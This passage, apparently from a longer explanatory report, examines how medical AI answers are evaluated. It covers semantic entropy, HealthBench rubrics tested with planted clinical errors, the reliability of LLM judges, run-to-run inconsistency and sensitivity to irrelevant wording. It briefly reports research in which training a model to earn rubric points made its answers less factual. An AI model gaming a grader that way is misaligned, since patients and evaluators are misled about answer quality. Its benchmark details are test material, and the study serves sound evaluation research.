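| GPT-4.1 | 0.933 | 0.863 | 0.641 |

On hard items, Qwen3-14B chose the false answer in 46.7% of pairs and the correct one in 26.2%. All three judge models are now old, and stronger models would probably do better.

Detailed criteria for each question raised the score on hard items to 0.736 for Qwen3-14B and 0.792 for GPT-4.1, but the models that wrote those criteria had access to the abstract on which the correct answer was based. A small program that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well. Patients' questions don't come with such an abstract, so Farrow and colleagues call MedHallu an unusually favorable test of this kind of grading.

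### Answers that change from one run to the next

Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, needs no correct answer for comparison. The user puts the same question to a model several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Once a week" and "every seven days" would be in the same group. In the simplest version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

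H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times how often to take methotrexate tablets for rheumatoid arthritis. Six answers mean once a week, three mean once a day and one means twice a week. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy H would be ln 10, or 2.30. A user could set a threshold below this maximum and send any question that scores above it to a pharmacist.

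The correct answer is once a week, and taking the drug every day can be fatal. Suppose the model outputs "once a day" all ten times. There is only one group, so p is 1 and H is −1 × ln 1, which is zero. Ten correct answers would also score zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, not falsehoods that the model has learned and repeats.

Entropy tests can also miss fabrication when the question contains a false detail. If a model explains an imaginary antibody the same way every time, the entropy of its answers is low and the test does not flag them.

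Comparing a model's repeated answers can also raise false alarms. A model asked for one side effect of methotrexate might say nausea, mouth ulcers or hair loss on different runs, and all of these would be true. The comparison can also miss omissions, since ten summaries that all leave out a penicillin allergy would still agree.

### How HealthBench is scored

Rubrics are now the leading way to grade open-ended medical answers. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write the conversations and their rubrics. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

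For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might award 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for explaining the possible causes. It might also deduct 8 points for telling the patient to drive to hospital. An answer that advises emergency care and explains the causes earns 14 of 20 points, or 70%. If it also tells the patient to drive, its score drops to 30%. If it instead gives the wrong dose of aspirin, it still scores 70%, because no criterion covers the dose.

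Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation each. Another 34 are shared across conversations, and each applies to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians consulted thought it relevant.

HealthBench Professional covers work that clinicians might give to a model. Its 525 tasks, from 190 physicians, involve advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and finding and summarising evidence. Its rubrics average 2.2 criteria per task, compared with 11.5 in the HealthBench sample that Farrow and colleagues used.

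### Planting errors in good answers

The Oxford-led group tested whether rubrics detect clinical errors by planting errors in answers and grading the answers again. They first drew up a taxonomy of 13 error types from published research and revised it with a panel of clinicians. The taxonomy is broader than most definitions of hallucination because it includes omissions and unnecessary referrals to emergency care.

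The original answers came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. The questions came from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which uses real cases posted online. Two models decided which error types could apply to each answer, and another model, which didn't see the rubric, made a copy with one error and no other changes. Software checked the size of the edit, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present, read naturally and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment.

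Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. Like Asgari and colleagues in their study of clinical notes, they considered whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They judged that it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

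In one pair, the edit replaced paracetamol or ibuprofen with aspirin as the recommended treatment for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers said this could change the child's care, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. In another, the edit attributed a correct figure about hair transplants to an invented study of 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect treatment, but a doctor thought it might persuade a patient to consent.

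### Errors that cost no points

A judge scored the original and the edited answer separately, using each benchmark's own rubric.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Edited answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

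On HealthBench, adding an error lowered the score in fewer than a third of cases. The results varied greatly by type of error. The next table shows how often the score stayed the same.

| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advising the patient to wait when they need care | 23.6% | 64.1% | 85.8% |
| Treatment error: recommending something that contradicts the evidence | 34.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% |
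| Missed contraindication: a treatment unsafe for this patient | 38.7% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Over-triage: sending a minor problem to emergency care | 41.8% | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Omission of a critical step or warning | 55.8% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56.0% | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| Fabricated evidence | 65.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| Additional diagnosis without support | 66.8% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Failure to seek information | 67.0% | 70.3% | 78.5% |
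| Wrong dose or schedule | 68.5% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| Overgeneralisation from limited evidence | 69.7% | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 71.9% | 80.3% | 90.9% |
| Overconfidence | 72.6% | 80.7% | 93.7% |

The figures for failure to seek information are unreliable, since they come from only six pairs on HealthBench and 14 on HealthBench Professional.

An unchanged score matters less for some planted errors than for others. Fabricated evidence was the most common planted error on HealthBench, and reviewers said it could change a patient's care in only half of their reviews. But every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said it could change the patient's care, and on all three benchmarks the scores for these errors distinguished the original answer from the edited one no better than chance.

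### Why a rubric misses a wrong dose

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong. To measure this, Farrow and colleagues had three models label whether each question-specific HealthBench criterion concerned the part of the answer that had been edited to plant an error. For 66% of the planted errors, no criterion did. The share was 24% for under-triage, 72% for wrong doses, 88% for wrong thresholds and 95% for fabricated evidence.

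Longer rubrics helped only slightly. With more criteria, fewer pairs tied, but the extra criteria often favoured the edited answer. The paired AUROC was 0.573 for the HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria and 0.597 for those with the most.

The researchers conclude that missing criteria are the main limitation, but there are probably others, because even the criteria that concerned the altered content had an average paired AUROC of just 0.609. Some of these criteria may have been worded too loosely to catch the change, or the judge may have applied them badly.

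### Adding criteria and searching the web

To help the judge, GPT-4.1, find errors, the researchers gave it a criterion for each of their 13 error types. It flagged 90.6% of the answers with fabricated evidence, 86.4% of those with over-triage and 61.8% of those with treatment errors, but only 30.8% of those with wrong doses, 16.7% of those with wrong thresholds and 2.2% of those with omissions.

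The 90.6% is not good evidence that GPT-4.1 can detect fabrication, because the model seems to have treated almost any added study as fake. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, it still called 29 of them fabricated, often on the grounds that the date was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong about eight out of ten. The samples are small.

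The group also tried checking facts with web searches. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and checked whether the results supported it. The test used 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score, and excluded omissions because they leave no claim to look up. GPT-4.1 listed the planted error among its claims for 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for 87.5% of these listed errors. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors, including all the fabricated evidence.

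But the same check also flagged the original text in 55.3% of the pairs. Nobody verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right. If they were all false alarms, and one answer in ten contained an error, only about one flag in seven would mark a real error, and a clinician would soon stop reading them. Searching medical sources instead of the open web might reduce the false alarms, but the researchers couldn't afford to test the system they had in mind, which split each answer into about 170 claims.

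### Whether LLM judges repeat their grades

All of these rubric results depend on a judge that may be unstable. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade the 1,921 HealthBench pairs on another day, at a temperature of 0. With every pair weighted equally, the overall paired AUROC barely changed, from 0.594 to 0.598. But the result changed for 13.1% of the pairs, each of which could be a win for the original answer, a tie or a win for the edited answer.

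Changing the judge had a larger effect. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded the same 2,039 pairs, but all three agreed on only 37.7% of them. Their paired AUROCs were all low, at 0.608, 0.656 and 0.619. The judges agreed more often on question-specific criteria than on general ones, which depend more on the judge's own knowledge.

A judge can also be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with experts. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 122 case summaries by medical students, five times each, at a temperature of 0. The rubric had six items, and two experts had already agreed on the correct grades. The table gives repeatability as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means identical grades on every run and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

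| Judge | Repeatability, instructions only | Grades matching the experts, instructions only | Grades matching the experts, with examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 59% | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 48% | 60% |

With instructions alone, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same grades every time, but about four in ten differed from the experts'. Mistral Large's grades varied more between runs but matched the experts' more often. Three worked examples with the experts' reasons helped Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B considerably.

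The models agreed fairly well with the experts on whether a summary was factually accurate, but most of the summaries were accurate, so this is a weak test of whether the models can spot an inaccurate one. These models are also older than the ones most benchmarks now use as judges.

Some benchmarks use more than one judge to limit the bias of any single model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and used two judges for nearly all the open-ended tasks. For HealthBench, the researchers used only GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, so their scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's. They also noticed that some newer judge models could correct poor reference answers, which Hou and colleagues found in several benchmarks. A judge that corrects them can credit a good response that the key would mark wrong, but it is no longer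 applying the key as written.

### What a high score shows

In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, GPT scored 88.0% on HealthBench, meaning its answers earned most of the points that physicians had assigned. The score is reasonable evidence that GPT sends urgent cases to a doctor, because planting an under-triage error lowered it in 72.8% of cases. It is much weaker evidence that GPT's doses are right, and almost no evidence of whether the studies it cites exist.

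A better score could come with more errors. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training a model to earn rubric points made its answers more complete but less factual. They found that planted errors were harder to detect in longer answers. The paired AUROC was 0.608 for o3, whose typical answer had 492 tokens, and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model whose typical answer had 204. But length explained less than half of the difference between models.

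The experiment doesn't show how often models make each kind of error on their own, so it can't be used to convert a HealthBench score into a hallucination rate. HealthBench will catch many of a model's mistakes if they are mostly bad advice about when to see a doctor, but if they are mostly wrong numbers and invented studies, the model could make many more of them with little effect on its score.

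## Whether the same question gets the same answer twice

When a user repeats a clinical question word for word, a current model nearly always phrases its answer differently and sometimes changes the decision. Published rates of changed decisions range from near zero to about 30% of repeats, depending on the task, the model and how the provider runs it.

### Treatment recommendations for cancer

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that specialists at a South Korean hospital had discussed over a year. The researchers gave each model the written summary of each case four times, in a new session every time, and asked it to recommend surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance or further evaluation. They used the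 ordinary web versions of the models, as a doctor might.

| Model | Repeats that differed from the first answer | Pairs of answers that agreed | First answers that matched the doctors | Average match over all four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 48.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 64.3% |

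GPT-4o was the least stable model, yet its first answers agreed with the doctors most often.

The first two columns measure stability differently. One compares every pair of answers, and the other compares each repeat with the first answer. Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy three times and surgery once for the same patient. Three of the six possible pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 50% regardless of order. When the repeats are compared with the first answer, all three differ if surgery came first, but only one differs if surgery came later. Over many cases the two measures should give similar results, unless the first answers happen to be unusual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks clearly less stable than GPT-5.2 in the first column and about equally stable in the second.

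Unusual first answers also distorted the comparison with the doctors. A study that asked each question once would have put GPT-4o 24 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in agreement with the doctors, but in the three later rounds GPT-4o matched them 61.4% of the time on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.9%. Chance may not fully explain the shift. In each later round, about 30 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers differed from its first ones, and an average of about 15 more matched the doctors', a more one-sided change than chance would usually produce. Jo and colleagues did not log the exact dates of their queries, so the product may have changed between rounds.

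None of the match rates is impressive, because the doctors chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases and a program that always recommended it would have matched them 72.0% of the time.

Some of the changes matter less than they seem, because Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment. A switch from "chemotherapy, then surgery" to "surgery" counted as a different recommendation, even though both plans include an operation. GPT-5.2's answers could also vary because ChatGPT's software sends each query to a faster or a slower version of the model, and users can't see which. But a doctor using these products would face the same variation.

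Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies that compared models with tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. Only nine repeated identical queries, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. In one of the nine, on breast cancer, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Konzmann and colleagues take this as a sign that stability varies between models, which is probably true, but the two studies also covered different cancers and cases.

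### Assessments of medical device documents

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested a narrower task than answering questions about cancer treatment, which often have more than one defensible answer. The model had to judge whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. For each of 70 prompts, built from public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents, it had to give a label ("satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine"), a reason and supporting quotes.

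Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days to 14 commercial deployments. These were seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each accessed through two services, such as the developer's own and a cloud company's. Twelve of the 14 deployments gave different labels for at least one prompt over the two days, and ten did so within a single day. For six of the deployments, the table shows the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs on the first day were not all the same.

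| Model and route | Label | Passages cited | Any of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |

These counts are higher than the chance that two runs disagree. For Claude Opus 5.5, the label changed at least once on 16% of the prompts, but two runs of the same prompt had different labels only 8% of the time.

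One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 gave three different labels for this requirement in five runs of the same prompt on one day. In one run, it answered "satisfied" and cited precision studies that used ten meters. In the next, it answered "not satisfied" and cited a different part of the same document, where researchers had tested each of five meters only twice. In the other three, it answered "cannot determine".

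The cited evidence changed more often than the label in 12 of the 14 deployments, and equally often in the other two. An expert is supposed to check the label against the quoted passages, so two reviewers who both receive "satisfied" may be checking different parts of the file, and only one of those parts may support the label.

Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence of stability. If a model has a 30% chance on each run of departing from its usual answer to a prompt, it will still give that answer in all five runs 17% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day. But the label changed between the first day and the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route, which a one-day test would have missed.

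### Why temperature zero does not fix it

Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious remedy, but many current products don't allow it. Suzuki requested a temperature of zero for every deployment, but eight rejected the setting. Google's four accept it, but according to the company's documentation, the setting has no effect. Most of the deployments were therefore probably still drawing tokens at random.

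Many of these models also reason before they answer, which gives random draws more chances to change the text. Yet when Suzuki set reasoning to its lowest level, the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of the eight deployments that allowed this setting. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 14 to 42. Reasoning may help a model reach the same conclusion by different paths. When Suzuki shortened the prompts by sending only a few relevant passages instead of whole documents, nine deployments still varied their text on at least 48 of 49 prompts.

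Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at a temperature of zero without reasoning, and through Anthropic's own service it still changed its label on four prompts. Batching can explain this, though the random draw can't, because batching affects the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions for every token, so the differences can still change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. The same prompt may therefore get a different answer when the service is busier.

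*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' identities from clinical notes, describes another cause of inconsistent answers. A cloud service may send identical requests to different types of hardware, which can round numbers differently. Outputs in the study were as long as 33,000 characters, so one early difference could change a lot of text.

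A model's answers can depend heavily on the hardware and software it runs on. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave four small medical models 91 multiple-choice questions on children's hormone disorders, at a temperature of zero, on two computers with different graphics processors and different versions of the software that runs calculations on them. Each model's accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, but its answers on the two machines matched for only 45% to 75% of the questions. The models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so many of their choices may have been close to ties, and stronger models would probably change fewer answers.

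Suzuki's most direct evidence on batching comes from Gemma 4 31B, an open model that anyone can run on their own server. Software can make the server do its additions in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With this software on and eight streams of requests arriving at once, all 350 outputs were identical to those from a server handling one request at a time. When only the software was turned off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. Batching alone can therefore change a decision. Using the software to prevent this made the run take 18% longer.

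Suzuki then made every step of a system deterministic, from reading scanned pages to finding the relevant passages and writing the assessment. The system produced 776 assessments from 337 documents, and every one was identical when Suzuki restarted the system, processed the documents in another order or moved the work to another machine with the same model of graphics processor. On a different model, 34 of the 776 labels changed. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, which built and sells the system, and is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the result.

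If a model gives the wrong label on one run in ten, it might repeat either the right label or the wrong one on every run once it is made deterministic.

### Different words, similar meaning

Studies that compare the meaning of whole answers report much more agreement. For *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) collected 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether a mother can pass the virus to her baby through breastfeeding. They asked both models each question 30 times at a temperature of 1.

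Their measure comes from Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. A program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For R answers with embeddings e₁ to e_R, the score is

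S = (2 / (R(R − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵣ, eₛ), summed over every pair

score = (S + 1) / 2

Thirty answers make 435 pairs, and the pairs' average score was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. Dalla Pria and colleagues conclude that both models' answers are stable in meaning on this subject.

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested four small open models and GPT-4.1-nano by asking each of them 100 consumer health questions ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers had unique wording, yet their average similarity in meaning was between 0.94 and 0.97. For example, Gemma 3 4B gave ten differently worded definitions of afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, that all meant much the same thing.

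Most rewording is probably harmless, but the scores overstate agreement. The last step in Shyr and colleagues' formula turns a cosine of 0 into a score of 0.5, so unrelated texts would get half the maximum score. GPT-5's score of 0.932 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.864.

Two answers on the same topic also tend to get a high similarity score even when one of them is wrong. Buskila used a related measure and warns that it has a "high baseline floor". Every model averaged about 0.85 when its answers were compared with reference answers, although an LLM judge's average marks for the same answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 out of 1. A measure that barely separates good answers from poor ones is unlikely to show when a model switches between them.

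### Reworded questions that seem to raise consistency

Dalla Pria and colleagues also reworded each question in five ways. They told the model to think step by step in one version, to compare possible explanations in another, and to start with a prior belief and update it with evidence in a third. They ran each version 30 times. GPT-5 scored 0.962 across the reworded versions, significantly higher than its 0.932 for identical questions, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same on both.

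Rewording a question is unlikely to make the answers more alike, so the higher score for reworded questions probably comes from how the scores are calculated. The method compares individual answers to identical questions, but for reworded questions it first averages the 30 embeddings for each version and then compares the five averages. This removes most of the variation between runs, and Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that it may raise the score.

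A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the wording of the question had no effect at all, and individual answers had an average cosine of c. The cosine between two averages of R answers would then be about

R × c / (1 + (R − 1) × c)

For GPT-5, c is 0.864 and R is 30, so this is 0.995, and the last step gives a score of 0.997. GPT-5's actual score was lower, at 0.962, so the rewording probably changed its answers somewhat.

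### How an average can hide a reversed decision

Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth out. In 29 of 30 runs the model advises continuing it, and in one run it advises stopping, which could lead to a stroke. All 30 answers include the same paragraphs about bleeding, clots and telling the dentist, so the texts differ by only a few words. Suppose the 29 matching answers score 0.97 with one another and 0.90 with the odd one. The odd answer is in only 29 of the 435 pairs, so the average is 0.965. That drop of 0.005 is much smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and nobody reading the average would notice it.

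The findings on meaning therefore don't contradict those on decisions. In Suzuki's test, GPT-6 Astra's text varied on all 70 prompts, while its label varied on six. Those six would barely affect an average similarity score, and counting every change of wording would make the other 64 look just as unstable. A better test compares the part of each answer that someone would act on, such as the drug, the dose or the advice to seek care, across runs. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, can also separate "continue" from "stop".

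The same gap exists for AI agents that can place orders in a patient's record. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reviews earlier work on repeated runs and finds that none of it compares the orders from one run to the next. An agent could complete its task on every run and still order a different test each time.

### Stable scores with changing answers

Exam scores can hide changes in the same way, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, gave GPT-4 the same 335 questions five times in late 2023. It scored between 80% and 82% each time but gave the same answer on all five attempts to only 79% of the questions. Between the third and fourth attempts, its score fell by just five questions:

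| Change between the third and fourth attempts | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 298 |
| Right, then wrong | 18 |
| Wrong, then right | 13 |
| Wrong, then wrong in a different way | 6 |

GPT-4's answers changed on 37 questions, more than seven times the change in its score. Llama 2 was slightly more consistent, giving the same answer every time on 81% of the questions, but it got only about half of them right.

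Newer models can be much more consistent on exam questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model JEV scored 88.3%, 88.0% and 88.1% on three runs through 1,273 questions and chose the same option all three times on 98.1% of them. Across the models tested, that share ranged from 92.3% to 100%.

On more open tasks, answers still change a lot between runs even when the average score is steady. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions that can have several correct answers, such as which hospital service a patient will need next. Its average F1 score moved by no more than one point between runs. The model gave exactly the same set of answers all five times on 29.7% to 74.9% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on how it received the patient's information. The average is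 good enough for comparing two products, but it doesn't show whether the one answer a doctor sees about a patient would be the same on another run.

### Stable answers and correct answers

On some clinical decisions, models' recommendations hardly change when the question is repeated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models cases involving a conflict of values, ten times each at a temperature of 1. For 11 of the 12, the typical case got the same recommendation all ten times. GPT-5.2 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro were among the steadiest, though their recommendations changed fairly often on the cancer cases tested by Jo and colleagues. The difference may come from the number of options, since the models chose between two recommendations in this study and among five in the cancer study. Jo and colleagues also used consumer websites, where they could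 not control the settings.

Physicians often disagreed about the cases involving values, but the models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. A doctor who got the same recommendation ten times might therefore think the choice was clear when colleagues would disagree. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) had physicians and models rate preventive measures for two patients, each in a short and a long visit. The physicians' ratings varied more, with a median standard deviation between 0.77 and 1.39, compared with between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models. Medicine without AI isn't uniform either, but disagreement between doctors is different from one doctor giving the same patient two answers, and a doctor can explain a change of mind.

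Asking several times and taking the most common answer should help when errors are random. In the cancer study, the most common answer agreed with the doctors two to seven percentage points more often than a single answer did on average. The true benefit may be smaller, because Jo and colleagues left out the five to ten cases per model with no single most common answer, and those were probably among the hardest.

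Voting across repeated runs can't correct an error that the model repeats. D'Amario and colleagues tested small models ten times on each question at a temperature of 0.3. Diabetica-7B gave the same answer on all ten runs to 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the best of the group, gave the same answer every time to 25 questions, and 11 of those were wrong.

Shyr and colleagues looked for a link between stability and accuracy on a much larger scale. They ran 518 licensing exam cases and 90 real cases of rare disease through three older models, using five prompt styles and 100 runs of each combination, or 912,000 responses in all. Physicians had already graded ChatGPT-4's diagnoses on the exam cases for correctness. With four of the five prompts, its correct diagnoses were no more repeatable than its incorrect ones.

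The exception was a prompt that asked the model to reason intuitively from symptoms and test results. With this prompt, correct diagnoses scored higher on a second measure, which Shyr and colleagues call internal repeatability. This measure uses the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step, with k set to 30. If H is the average entropy of those probabilities, in bits, the score is 1 − H / log₂ k. A model that was evenly split between two tokens at every step would have an H of 1 and a score of 0.80. The name is a little misleading, because the score reflects how evenly the probabilities are spread within each run, not how much the runs differ. A model that splits its probability between "kidney failure" and "renal failure" gets a lower score even though the diagnosis is the same.

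## Whether irrelevant changes to a question change the answer

Irrelevant changes to a medical question, such as typing errors or the use of a drug's brand name, change some of the answers. The effect is typically a few percentage points beyond the variation between identical runs, though it exceeds ten points for some models. Much higher figures, including a 2026 finding that 94% of correct answers fail under testing, come from experiments in which many of the changes were relevant to the question.

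### How the tests work

A robustness test compares a model's answers before and after an irrelevant change. Because answers also vary between identical runs, researchers have to subtract that ordinary variation:

effect of the change = share of answers that differ after the change − share that differ when the original is repeated

If a model changes its advice on 10 of 100 messages when a researcher resubmits them unchanged, and on 17 when the researcher first adds extra spaces, the spaces account for only 7 of the 17 percentage points.

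Other studies compare accuracy before and after the change. Random variation should affect both versions equally, so there is no need to subtract it, but here too accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

Neither method helps if the change was relevant after all. A doctor might reasonably give different advice to a patient who calls a pain "unbearable".

### Brand names and the order of information

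Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,400 real patient cases in a simulated clinical setting in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the models were sensitive to both the order and the amount of information. Sensitivity to order is a weakness, because the order of test results shouldn't matter if the prompt contains all of them. Sensitivity to the amount is harder to judge, because an extra result can justify a different diagnosis.

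Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name is a cleaner test. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions. Two doctors removed questions whose meaning changed with the new name, such as one about an intravenous drug that now named a brand of skin cream.

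Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points across 23 models, although two improved. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6%, and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. GPT-3.5's reported accuracy was 97%, well above GPT-4o's, which is hard to believe and casts some doubt on the figures for commercial models.

The larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so they mostly had the knowledge they needed. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the original questions. They found overlapping text for 99% of MedQA's test questions in Dolma, a public collection of training text, compared with 34% of MedMCQA's. If memorisation were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, but they fell more on MedMCQA. A model trained only on Dolma lost three points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA,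 but its original MedQA score was just 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little room for a drop.

A simpler explanation is that brand names appear less often in training data. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Memorisation also fits poorly with the results of *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026). Altering the questions lowered models' scores, but the drops did not match the models' estimated exposure to the exams in training.

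### Typing errors, spacing and tone

Patients' messages vary much more than exam questions do. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 messages, a mix of Reddit posts and questions from fictional cancer patients, and altered them in nine ways. They excluded conditions specific to one sex. They then checked whether GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

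The table gives the increase in changed recommendations, in percentage points, after subtracting the variation between repeated runs. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
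| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

All but one of these increases, the effect of extra spaces on tests and referrals, were statistically significant.

The first five rows are the best evidence that irrelevant changes matter, because a simple program made those edits and capital letters clearly don't change what a patient needs. The other four rows are less clear evidence. Llama-3-8B, a small model, did the rewriting and may have altered some facts. Colourful wording can also suggest that a symptom is more severe, and a patient's sex affects the likelihood of many diseases that both sexes get, such as gallstones.

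Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the edits must have corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced. Worryingly, though, putting a message in lower case increased wrong advice to stay at home by 4.6 percentage points, and colourful wording increased it by 5.9.

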